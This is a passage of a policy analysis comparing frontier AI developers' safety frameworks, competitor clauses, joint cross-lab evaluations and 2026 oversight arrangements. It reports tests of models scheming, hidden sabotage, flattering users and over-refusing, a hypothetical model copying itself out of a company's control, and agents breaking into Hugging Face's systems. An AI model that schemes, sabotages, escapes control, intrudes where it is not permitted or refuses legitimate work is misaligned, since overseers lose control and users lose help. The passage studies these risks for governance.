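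At Anthropic, the result would cross no threshold, because none of the four in its policy concerns cyberattacks. But a model that breaks into well-protected systems might also get past Anthropic's own controls, which bears on the sabotage threshold, and the risk report would have to discuss that. The policy would not oblige Anthropic to delay anything, since its promises to delay cover only models past the automated-research threshold. The company could still choose to hold the model back, and it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its rules don't cover. It also describes the policy as only one part of its approach to safety, so an outsider can't tell from this document what Anthropic would do.

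Meta's reviewers would start with the potential harm because, according to METR's extracts, Meta defines its thresholds by whether frontier AI would "uniquely enable" one of a list of threat scenarios that could end in catastrophe. Finding flaws in 12 systems might not meet the critical threshold if, say, shutting down a power grid also took inside knowledge that the model lacked. The risk would then be rated high or moderate, depending on how much the model helped. If the risk were rated critical, Meta would stop development only if it could not mitigate the risk, whereas OpenAI would have to stop before working out safeguards.

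| | What the reviewers ask | Strongest consequence of this result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Can the model break into many hardened systems unaided? | Development halts until the company specifies safeguards |
| Anthropic | Does it add to the risk of sabotage? | The company discusses it in a risk report and may choose to pause |
| Meta | Would it enable a catastrophic attack? | Development stops if the company cannot reduce the risk |

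The same result could halt one company's work but not another's. A joint body that collected only the announcements might conclude that OpenAI had built the more dangerous model, even though the two models could be equally capable and only OpenAI had a threshold to cross. Undeclared caveats misled NATO commanders in a similar way, but the joint body could find this difference by reading public documents.

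### Competitor clauses

OpenAI's competitor clause allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

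Anthropic's clauses on holding back cover three situations. If it has a model past the automated-research threshold and "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that case, it will match their level of safety, delaying if necessary. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so but will not necessarily delay.

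Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, which may well be the most likely situation. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and its competitors don't all have strong safeguards.

The two companies' clauses also have opposite effects when a company is unsure what its rivals are doing. OpenAI must confirm a rival's lapse before it relaxes its own safeguards, so they stay in place until it can. Anthropic's promise to delay takes effect only if it has evidence about its rivals, and without that evidence it is free to proceed. Anthropic writes that in many cases it won't have enough information and will have to use its best judgement.

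The other companies' texts are looser. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Meta's word "uniquely" more naturally means "compared with tools other than frontier AI", but it could work as a competitor clause if it meant "compared with rival models". xAI commits to little, writing that it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures, so it hardly needs an exception.

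### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's policy used to be the strictest on this point. In the first version, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless measures kept the risk acceptable. The commitment was never quite unconditional, though. Mengesha notes that Anthropic already allowed for lower safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without them, and calls this a relaxation of commitments.

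Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. In its view, if one paused while others continued with weak protections, those others would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for.

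The argument is sound if other developers would continue at the same speed whatever Anthropic did, but weaker if they are waiting to see what Anthropic does before they decide. In the minimum-effort game with eight players, each 90 per cent reliable, a player should choose the highest effort only if the chance that all seven others will do so is at least 50 per cent. That chance is 48 per cent, but it rises to 53 per cent if one of the seven has made a promise that everyone believes, which makes the highest effort worth choosing. The game doesn't fully match the situation of real developers, because a company can gain customers when a competitor stops. Even so, a firm promise may matter most to other developers in the doubtful cases where Anthropic has now withdrawn it.

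Another objection, which applies to competitor clauses in general, is that each exception can trigger the next. Two companies might both have safeguards that rate 8 out of 10 and a clause like OpenAI's that requires each to stay one point above the other. If each sees only part of what the other does and underrates it by two points, the first company will think its rival is at 6 and move to 7. The rival will then think the first is at 5 and move to 6. After one more round, they are at 5 and 4, although neither set out to be careless and both kept to their clauses as they understood them.

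OpenAI's conditions should slow such a slide. Rigorous confirmation is meant to keep one company from underrating the other's safeguards, and a public announcement gives the other a chance to correct the mistake. If both could see each other's safeguards accurately, neither would have had a reason to move. The objection is therefore about how well developers can observe one another, and at present each relies largely on what the others choose to publish. Anthropic's policy includes a different, partial check. When Anthropic cites its rivals to justify going ahead, it must publish its analysis of them and acknowledge any significant risk its own models pose.

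### Common duties above separate policies

Governments have mostly accepted that each developer will write its own policy, and have tried to require certain contents. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies.

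The Seoul commitments have no enforcement mechanism, so nobody has ruled on whether Anthropic's new policy is compatible with them. The policy seems at least in tension with the promise not to proceed. Anthropic could reply that the commitments let each company define intolerable risk, and that the relevant risk is the combined risk to society from all developers. That freedom to define the key term makes room for almost any policy, which probably helped to get 16 companies to sign.

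The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, carries more weight because companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It also lets companies write their own safety policies. According to the passage METR quotes, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. This ensures that a company always has another threshold ahead as its models improve, though it could still set that threshold far beyond what they can currently do. The code also requires every signatory to assess certain risks, including cyberattacks, and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

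A company can therefore have two sets of rules, one of its own and one for the authorities. Anthropic writes that where the law requires more than its policy covers, it will address those requirements in separate documents. The cyber result that crossed no threshold in its own policy might therefore still count under the European code. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet the European code and a Californian law. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation that goes beyond current legal requirements. The White House accord of September 2026 adds voluntary rules to these.

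California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, which makes a company's own promises legally binding. It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep those promises general, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise. Two companies with identical safety practices could face quite different legal risks depending on how candidly they described those practices.

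### Pausing together

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a way for developers to respond jointly when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. The model's developer pauses certain work and notifies the other developers, who pause related work. The companies resume only once the capabilities have been analysed, precautions are in place, and agreed safety thresholds are met. The paper describes four versions of the scheme, which give a company that wants to stay vague different ways to do so.

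| Version | Why developers pause | Where a company could stay vague |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Choosing its own tests and what counts as failing them |
| Agreement | They have promised one another to pause under set conditions | Negotiating loose conditions, or a narrow meaning of "related work" |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests everyone's models, and they have agreed to pause if any fails | Limiting which models the auditor sees, and when |
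| Law | They have a legal duty to test and to pause | Lobbying over the definition of a dangerous capability |

In every version, companies are tempted not to look hard for danger, because finding it may force them to stop their own work. Under the agreement, a company that finds danger also stops everyone else's work, which makes it unpopular but at least protects its competitive position. In the voluntary version it may stop alone, so it does best to run tests its model will pass. The shared auditor looks strongest on this point, because a single outsider applies the same tests to everyone and doesn't lose sales when a model fails. The auditor would need an income that didn't depend on pleasing the companies, and the right to test models still in development. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had inspectors of roughly this kind, but closing the Peach Bottom plant took action by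 the regulator.

Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme promising but saw antitrust law as a main obstacle, since competitors who agree to stop work may look like a cartel. A legal duty to stop avoids that problem, but it takes longer to arrange, and a statute that names particular tests may be out of date by the time it takes effect.

### Filing plans in advance

Mengesha argues that existing policies are almost entirely about prevention. They contain tests, thresholds and conditions for release, but very little on what companies should do together once prevention has failed. One of the paper's examples is a model that copies itself out of a company's control and then fails to improve itself. This case would fall between the usual categories, and no one would have an agreed procedure for it. The developer, the government and the cloud company whose machines the model was running on might first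 discuss the problem while it was happening.

This criticism seems largely right about OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. They specify in detail who inside the company approves a release, but they don't make anyone responsible for calling a competitor.

As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a registry of responses filed in advance. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. For each scenario, a company would file what would trigger action, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and overlaps, such as two companies each counting on the other to act first. The scenarios could be shared widely, and the plans only with the participants and the authority. Mengesha thinks a basic version would need little more than a set of scenarios, some willing companies, a reviewer and regular exercises.

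Companies have good reasons to file vague plans. Mengesha points out that ambiguity preserves a firm's bargaining power with regulators and competitors, and that one way the registry could fail is if companies file plans they lack the capacity or intention to carry out. The bonds meant to prevent this could encourage vagueness. Suppose a company posts a $100 million bond, which it loses if it fails to act when its declared trigger occurs. It estimates a 30 per cent chance that the trigger will occur, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then rather not act. Its expected loss is up to $15 million under a precise plan, but almost nothing under a plan to "take appropriate measures if risks become serious", because nobody could prove that the trigger had occurred.

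Mengesha proposes rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts. In this example, the reward for precision would have to be worth about $15 million more than the reward for vagueness. Government contracts might well be worth that much to a large developer, but only if officials were prepared to refuse one over a poorly written plan. Reviewers who grade plans on paper may also end up rewarding good writing, so exercises are probably a better test. If a company has committed in its plan to cutting off a dangerous model within an hour, the authority can ask who would do it and watch them try.

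### Whether companies follow their policies

Readers can't tell from a written policy whether the company follows it, and the best evidence on that so far comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's (2026) policy history includes an October 2024 review of how well the company had followed the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

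Anthropic's lapses were small, and it deserves some credit for admitting them. But it found them, judged their seriousness and changed the rule on its own. It now commissions an outside review about once a year. The review covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were sensible.

Some policy statements are worded too loosely for a developer to violate. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. On 18 August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewrite was under way, and two weeks later OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level. If the rewrite wasn't finished by then, OpenAI hadn't done what it expected to do, but it hadn't broken a promise. When the 2025 text appeared, AI Lab Watch wrote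 in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the text "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

A developer's practice can also be stricter than its written policy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes keeping training runs for the company's most advanced models off the live internet and requiring a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The 2025 framework contains no general ban on live internet access during training. According to the same post, these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whose review of test results was a fixed step in 2025. This could be a real change or loose wording in a blog post.

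Outsiders find it hard to establish even who does the work. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. OpenAI's framework doesn't settle the question, because it assigns decisions to the advisory group and management, and its text would stay the same if the teams below them were reorganised.

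Employees are best placed to notice a breach. Both companies let staff report suspected violations, and Anthropic accepts anonymous reports and promises to protect the people who make them. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it will promptly notify its board and "may" also notify the public.

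## Joint tests of AI models

When a developer applies its own safety policy, it relies mostly on tests it designed and ran itself. In a joint test, separate organisations examine the same model, or one another's models, while keeping their own methods and rules. A company gives up much less independence by joining such a test than by promising to pause, which may be why rivals have actually run joint tests.

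### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house tests on each other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company included its own models for comparison. Both companies looked for harmful tendencies, such as deceiving users or helping criminals, but neither tried to estimate how often these appear in ordinary use.

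All six models were already available to the public, and the testers used them through the same programming interface (API) that paying developers use. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models that would have interfered with the tests, but the models kept the caution they had learned in training. The results therefore apply to the models themselves rather than to products such as ChatGPT, which can have further filters and instructions.

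The companies did not have equal access to each other's models. OpenAI could quote Claude's written reasoning at length, but Anthropic had to leave out any test that relied on a model's private reasoning. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, a stronger OpenAI model, because it required an interface that did not work with Anthropic's tools. Before publishing, the companies showed each other their results to avoid major misunderstandings.

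| Tester and subject | Main result | Known distortion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: users who contradict the operator's instructions | Claude models held to the instructions slightly better than o3 | OpenAI's testers had developed the prompts against its own models |
| OpenAI: jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's training | Claude models did somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini | The automatic grader made more mistakes about Claude's answers |
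| OpenAI: factual questions without web access | Claude models refused up to 70 per cent; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors | Models do far better with web access |
| OpenAI: scheming, in 13 staged tasks run 100 times each | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, with almost no difference between the companies | Most tasks targeted OpenAI's smaller reasoning models |
| Anthropic: helping with misuse | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Opus 4, and o3 and Sonnet 4 were the most cautious | Scores depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts |
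| Anthropic: flattering users | Every model except o3 had some trouble with this | As above |
| Anthropic: hidden sabotage | Claude models succeeded more often | The set-up handicapped OpenAI's models |

The results are most convincing where the two companies agree. Both found, using different tests, that o3 resisted misuse well and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did not. Anthropic also rated o3 as highly as its own models or higher, which was not in its commercial interest. Its verdict on o4-mini is less clear. The summary of its report ranks o4-mini alongside o3, but a later passage groups it with the models that did worse on many measures.

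Each company also found that its rival's models refused too much. OpenAI's figure of 70 per cent comes from questions about facts, where a refusal may mean that the model doesn't know the answer. Anthropic staged high-stakes scenarios and counted how often models refused requests that carried little real risk. o3 had the highest rate, about 4 per cent of conversations, compared with less than 1 per cent for Sonnet 4. These findings don't contradict each other, but they measure different kinds of refusal, so presenting both as a single "refusal rate" would mislead readers.

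### How the set-up changed the scores

Both companies warned against precise comparisons. Bowman and colleagues had built their main test environment for Claude, and it handled software tools through plain text instead of OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6 per cent of all conversations, often by announcing that they would use a tool and then stopping. Bowman and colleagues thought these errors made the results of their most complex tests, including those on deception, less clear, but did not substantially change the results on misuse or flattery.

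The two reports sometimes describe the same model under different conditions. OpenAI usually let Claude reason before answering, while Anthropic turned reasoning off in its main tests. This choice can affect the results. OpenAI found that Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on.

In another test, OpenAI told each model to act as a mathematics tutor and never give away an answer, then tried to talk it into giving one. OpenAI's models accept a separate message from the developer, which OpenAI left out of the comparison because Claude has no equivalent. When OpenAI put the message back, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose to above 0.75. Leaving it out made the comparison fairer, but it also made OpenAI's models look weaker than they would be in a well-built product.

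Grading also caused problems. In one jailbreak test, a landlord asked how to turn away families and disabled people without admitting the reason. Sonnet 4 refused, and the automatic grader counted this as a success. Opus 4 ignored the discriminatory request and listed lawful ways to screen tenants, which the grader counted as a failure. After reading many such answers, OpenAI concluded that grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models on this test.

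Grading errors alone can produce a large gap between the scores of two equally safe models. Suppose each model responds safely to 95 per cent of harmful requests, but the grader wrongly fails one in ten of the first model's safe answers and one in fifty of the second's. If the grader makes no other mistakes, the models score 85.5 and 93.1 per cent, a difference of 7.6 percentage points.

### Was there a second round?

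Bowman and colleagues wrote that close coordination with another developer takes a lot of organising and requires experience with unfamiliar models. They expected joint testing to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing and thought that publishing test materials for anyone to use would reach more developers. OpenAI was keener on further rounds and suggested that more standardised tools would make them easier.

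No second exchange appears to have followed by late 2026, although the companies came close to arranging one. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported the talks on 21 September 2026. The South Korean broadcaster SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* gives the fullest summary. Lawyers for both companies had worked on a legally binding agreement earlier that year. A person familiar with the talks did not know whether the companies had concluded it before July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Both companies declined to comment.

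Other outlets disagree about what happened next. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the negotiations as still under way in September. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but relied on another programme's summary of the reporting. Both accounts have weak support.

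The proposed terms are better established. According to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*, each company would have tested only the other's commercially available models and kept none of the other's data. A ban on keeping data should ease the fear that a rival will use a model's answers to train a cheaper copy. But if those answers count as data, the ban could also make the results harder to check. The 2025 reports are persuasive partly because they quote what the models wrote.

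In July 2026, Elon Musk of xAI proposed that rival labs test each other's AI models before release. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* reported the proposal and his suggestion that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks. In September he extended the idea to three or four Chinese companies. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reported that he admitted his competitors had not accepted the proposal.

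The developers had some reasons for caution. A tester with early access learns where a rival's product is weak before customers do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also worried that cooperation between leading developers could break antitrust law. SBS reported that paying subscribers had filed an antitrust suit on 20 September over his call for the industry to slow down and other executives' support for it. An agreement to test should be easier to defend than an agreement to slow down, because it doesn't by itself keep any product off the market. It would look more like an agreement to slow down if a bad result obliged a company to delay a product.

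### The international network's exercises

Governments have run joint tests with a different aim, to find out whether separate institutes get the same answer when they measure the same thing. Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that describes this work more closely.

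| Exercise | Participants | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Academic knowledge, invented facts and multilingual ability in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, United Kingdom | Safeguards of two freely downloadable models in ten languages |
| July 2025 | The same nine | AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with software tools |

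For the second exercise, the participants used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. An AI grader and human reviewers judged the answers. The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm, and the AI grader's reliability varied too. A difference in results between two languages could therefore come from the model, the translation or the grader. The participants concluded that translations should fit the local culture and that human reviewers needed clearer instructions.

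Singapore led the part of the third exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks. The participants focused more on testing methods than on scores. An agent's score depends on more settings than a chatbot's, including which tools it has, how long it may work and how many attempts it gets. If an agent has a 30 per cent chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, an institute that allows one attempt will record a success 30 per cent of the time, while one that allows five and counts any success will record one about 83 per cent of the time. Someone who compared these figures without knowing the settings might think the second institute had tested a much stronger agent.

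Papers on the second and third exercises appeared in January 2026, but comparable testing was still mostly a goal later that year. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report by contributors from China and other countries, assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI and found that most were weaker in technical testing than in setting up institutions. It recommended coordinating safety tests to produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence".

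### What testers must agree on

How much testers must settle beforehand depends on whether they want to compare scores or find problems that the other side has missed.

| | To compare scores | To find missed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Identical | Named in the report |
| Access and safeguards | The same for every tester | Enough to run the tests, and described |
| Prompts | Shared, with checked translations | Each tester's own |
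| Attempts, tools and reasoning | Fixed, or varied on purpose | Each tester's own, and described |
| Scoring | Common rules, checked by people | Each tester's own, and described |
| Disclosure | Settled before testing | Settled before testing |

OpenAI and Anthropic were mainly looking for missed problems, so it helped that each used its own tests. If both had used the same prompts, they would probably have missed the same things. OpenAI noted that some of Anthropic's tests covered subjects outside OpenAI's usual work, such as whether a model would report its employer's wrongdoing to the press. The network's institutes need far more in common, since differences in prompts or settings could otherwise explain any difference in results.

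In both kinds of test, the participants should agree on disclosure before anyone sees a result. A company that scores badly has a strong reason to argue about what the other side may publish, and it may sincerely believe that the test was unfair. Exchanging reports before publication, as the companies did in 2025, helps to catch errors. It also lets each company ask for gentler wording, although nothing in the two reports suggests that either did.

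Testers can keep their private test questions, their safety policies and their own interpretation of the results in either case.

### Why a shared result doesn't settle what to do

In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. According to NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute, the two ran "separate but complementary tests" and gave OpenAI their findings before the release. Neither institute could block the launch, and OpenAI decided how to respond to the findings.

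Companies that agree on every test result may still reach different decisions, because their policies set different thresholds and they may disagree about how bad a delay would be. The supervisors of Fortis likewise shared information but disagreed about how urgent the problem was.

The 2025 exchange also can't show how a company behaves when a rival's finding threatens a launch, because the models tested were already in use. Before the reports came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which it described as substantially better on several of the weaknesses. The agreement under discussion in 2026 would also have excluded unreleased models. Companies choose which joint tests to enter, and so far the two rivals have exchanged only released models.

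Testing before release would put much more pressure on both sides. The developer would have reason to dispute a bad result, and its rival to exaggerate one. They might also go easy on each other, since each would soon need the other's approval. Musk argued that a company that released a model despite a rival's warning would face "enormous" liability. That risk could make companies take warnings seriously, but Ehsan points out that it also gives them a reason not to let a rival test their models at all. An assessor who doesn't sell a competing model has less reason to exaggerate, which is an argument for the embedded evaluators that OpenAI began to admit in November 2026.

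## Agreements for joint oversight of AI developers

In the second half of 2026, AI developers went beyond testing one another's released models and began to accept some oversight of how they build new ones. The table compares their new arrangements with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

| Arrangement | Who joins | What they promise | Who checks | Penalty |
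|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Large American developers | To share safety methods and information about threats | Nobody | None |
| Embedded evaluators, from September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Access for outside assessors | The assessors, within agreed limits | Bad publicity |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, an outside auditor, board review | Each company's own auditor and board | None |
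| Paris call, November 2026 | Six governments and ten companies | Some independent testing, early warnings, shutdowns | Unclear | Unclear |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Common standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Undecided | Undecided |

In every arrangement already running, each company still writes its own safety policy and decides for itself whether to train or release a model.

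### The White House accord

Executives of six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026 after a meeting with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan. Each company promised to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give its oversight staff enough power to keep models out of computer systems they should not access. Each also promised to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee review reports on the controls. Trump described the commitments as "morally binding", and nobody announced a penalty for breaking them.

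Administration officials met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

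These dates fall in a slightly awkward order. An auditor who starts work on 1 January may have no minimum standards to audit against for a month, and a board committee that meets on the last possible day may review compliance with standards that are only hours old. This may not matter much in the long run, and fixed dates at least let outsiders see in January whether the companies have done what they said they would.

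The word "internal" probably matters more, because each company sets its own minimum. One company could require a person to approve every connection that an AI agent makes to the internet, while another only has someone read the logs once a week. Both could pass their audits, and a customer couldn't tell from the results which company was more careful. The accord is stronger than the early version of Responsible Care, which had no outside checks, but each AI company picks its own auditor. CNA's account of the December statement mentions no duty to publish audit findings.

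The accord's looseness probably explains who signed it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The accord is compatible with that view, and it covers Meta, xAI and Nvidia, none of which helped to plan the standards authority. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and that the companies might do more later.

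Critics object that the accord takes the place of a law. Duball calls it a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is stuck on. Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The companies might answer that with Congress stuck, the realistic alternative to the accord was nothing. That may be right, but it assumes that the accord does not reduce the pressure on Congress to act.

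### A standards authority without a government

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for advanced AI, based on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for deception and for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but later required to release a model in the United States.

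Thirty days would be a large improvement on what outside testers get now. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* cites SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five working days with Astra before release, but it got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. Thirty calendar days contain about 21, so Hassabis's proposal would just about meet that standard if companies used the full period.

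The compulsory stage of the plan needed government support, but a draft executive order failed to win enough backing inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. A Chinese summary of the same reporting, 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed new oversight. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it would get further involved.

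In mid-September 2026, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reported that OpenAI had confirmed it was working with the other two companies on the project. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three hoped to launch a body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Most of what outsiders know about the project comes from unnamed people, and the body does not appear to have launched by early December.

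As 李 describes the plan, the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members thought the center lacked the resources to keep up. The group had also not decided who would have to join, and Stan found no account of what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

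The choice of leaders shows how hard it will be to keep the authority independent. The people under discussion for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the Commerce Department's centre. The group had not yet contacted some of the people on its list. METR assesses OpenAI's models and would presumably want the authority's certificate. Christiano would be advising on standards for a company in which his foundation has a stake. Both are well qualified, but their expertise makes such ties more likely. NPR counts only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, and Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked on nuclear plants, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

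### The cartel objection and antitrust law

In September, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect.

Gomez runs a smaller competitor, so he has an interest in saying this, but the worry is reasonable. Testing, paperwork and auditors cost roughly the same for a small company as for a large one. A cost of $10 million a year would be 5 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $200 million and 0.02 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. The authority's reported scope adds to the worry. According to 李, the planners expected to leave Meta and many developers of freely downloadable models out of the first round, but the standards could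 apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The authority would set that threshold, so these companies could come under rules that their rivals had written.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended cooperation that same week. He said that it was good for the industry to coordinate and make sure it had enough time to work safely, and that people get scared when they think some companies might not do the right thing. This answers people who oppose any cooperation between developers, a position Gomez did not take. A better reply is that a standard for only the most capable models would not burden most small companies, as long as the threshold stays high and customers don't start asking every company for a certificate. In November, Cohere signed the Paris call alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that Gomez objects more to three rivals running the body than to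 common promises.

Antitrust law raises a related difficulty, because American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Courts usually tolerate standards that competitors write together, because buyers benefit from them, but how the competitors wrote them can matter. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's annual meeting with about 230 recruits to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. The proposal to admit plastic lost by four votes. The Supreme Court held that the steel makers were not immune from antitrust law merely because they had acted through a private safety association.

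*National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) is less favorable to developers who want to agree to slow down. A professional society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. The Supreme Court rejected that defence, holding that competitors cannot justify restricting competition by arguing that competition is itself harmful. The usual argument for slowing AI development together, that racing makes each company careless, looks quite similar.

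Some of a standards body's rules would be more open to antitrust challenge than others. A common form for reporting incidents restricts hardly anything. A rule that no member may release a model until the authority has had it for 30 days keeps products from customers, though only briefly and for the same time for every member. If customers or insurers came to require membership, expulsion would start to work as a penalty, but it might also look like a boycott.

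FINRA has a protection from antitrust claims that the new authority would lack. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed stock-exchange members to fix commission rates, which would normally be a plain violation of antitrust law, because Congress had given the federal securities regulator the power to supervise those rates. Without a government supervisor, the AI companies would have to defend their rules on the merits. Going ahead without the government let them start sooner, but it left them without the best legal defence and the most likely source of real penalties. An act of Congress could provide both. The suit that paying subscribers filed in September over calls for a slowdown may give an early idea of how courts see the question.

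### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone furthest with embedded evaluators, which raise fewer antitrust problems because each company makes its own arrangement. On 12 September, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access". Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

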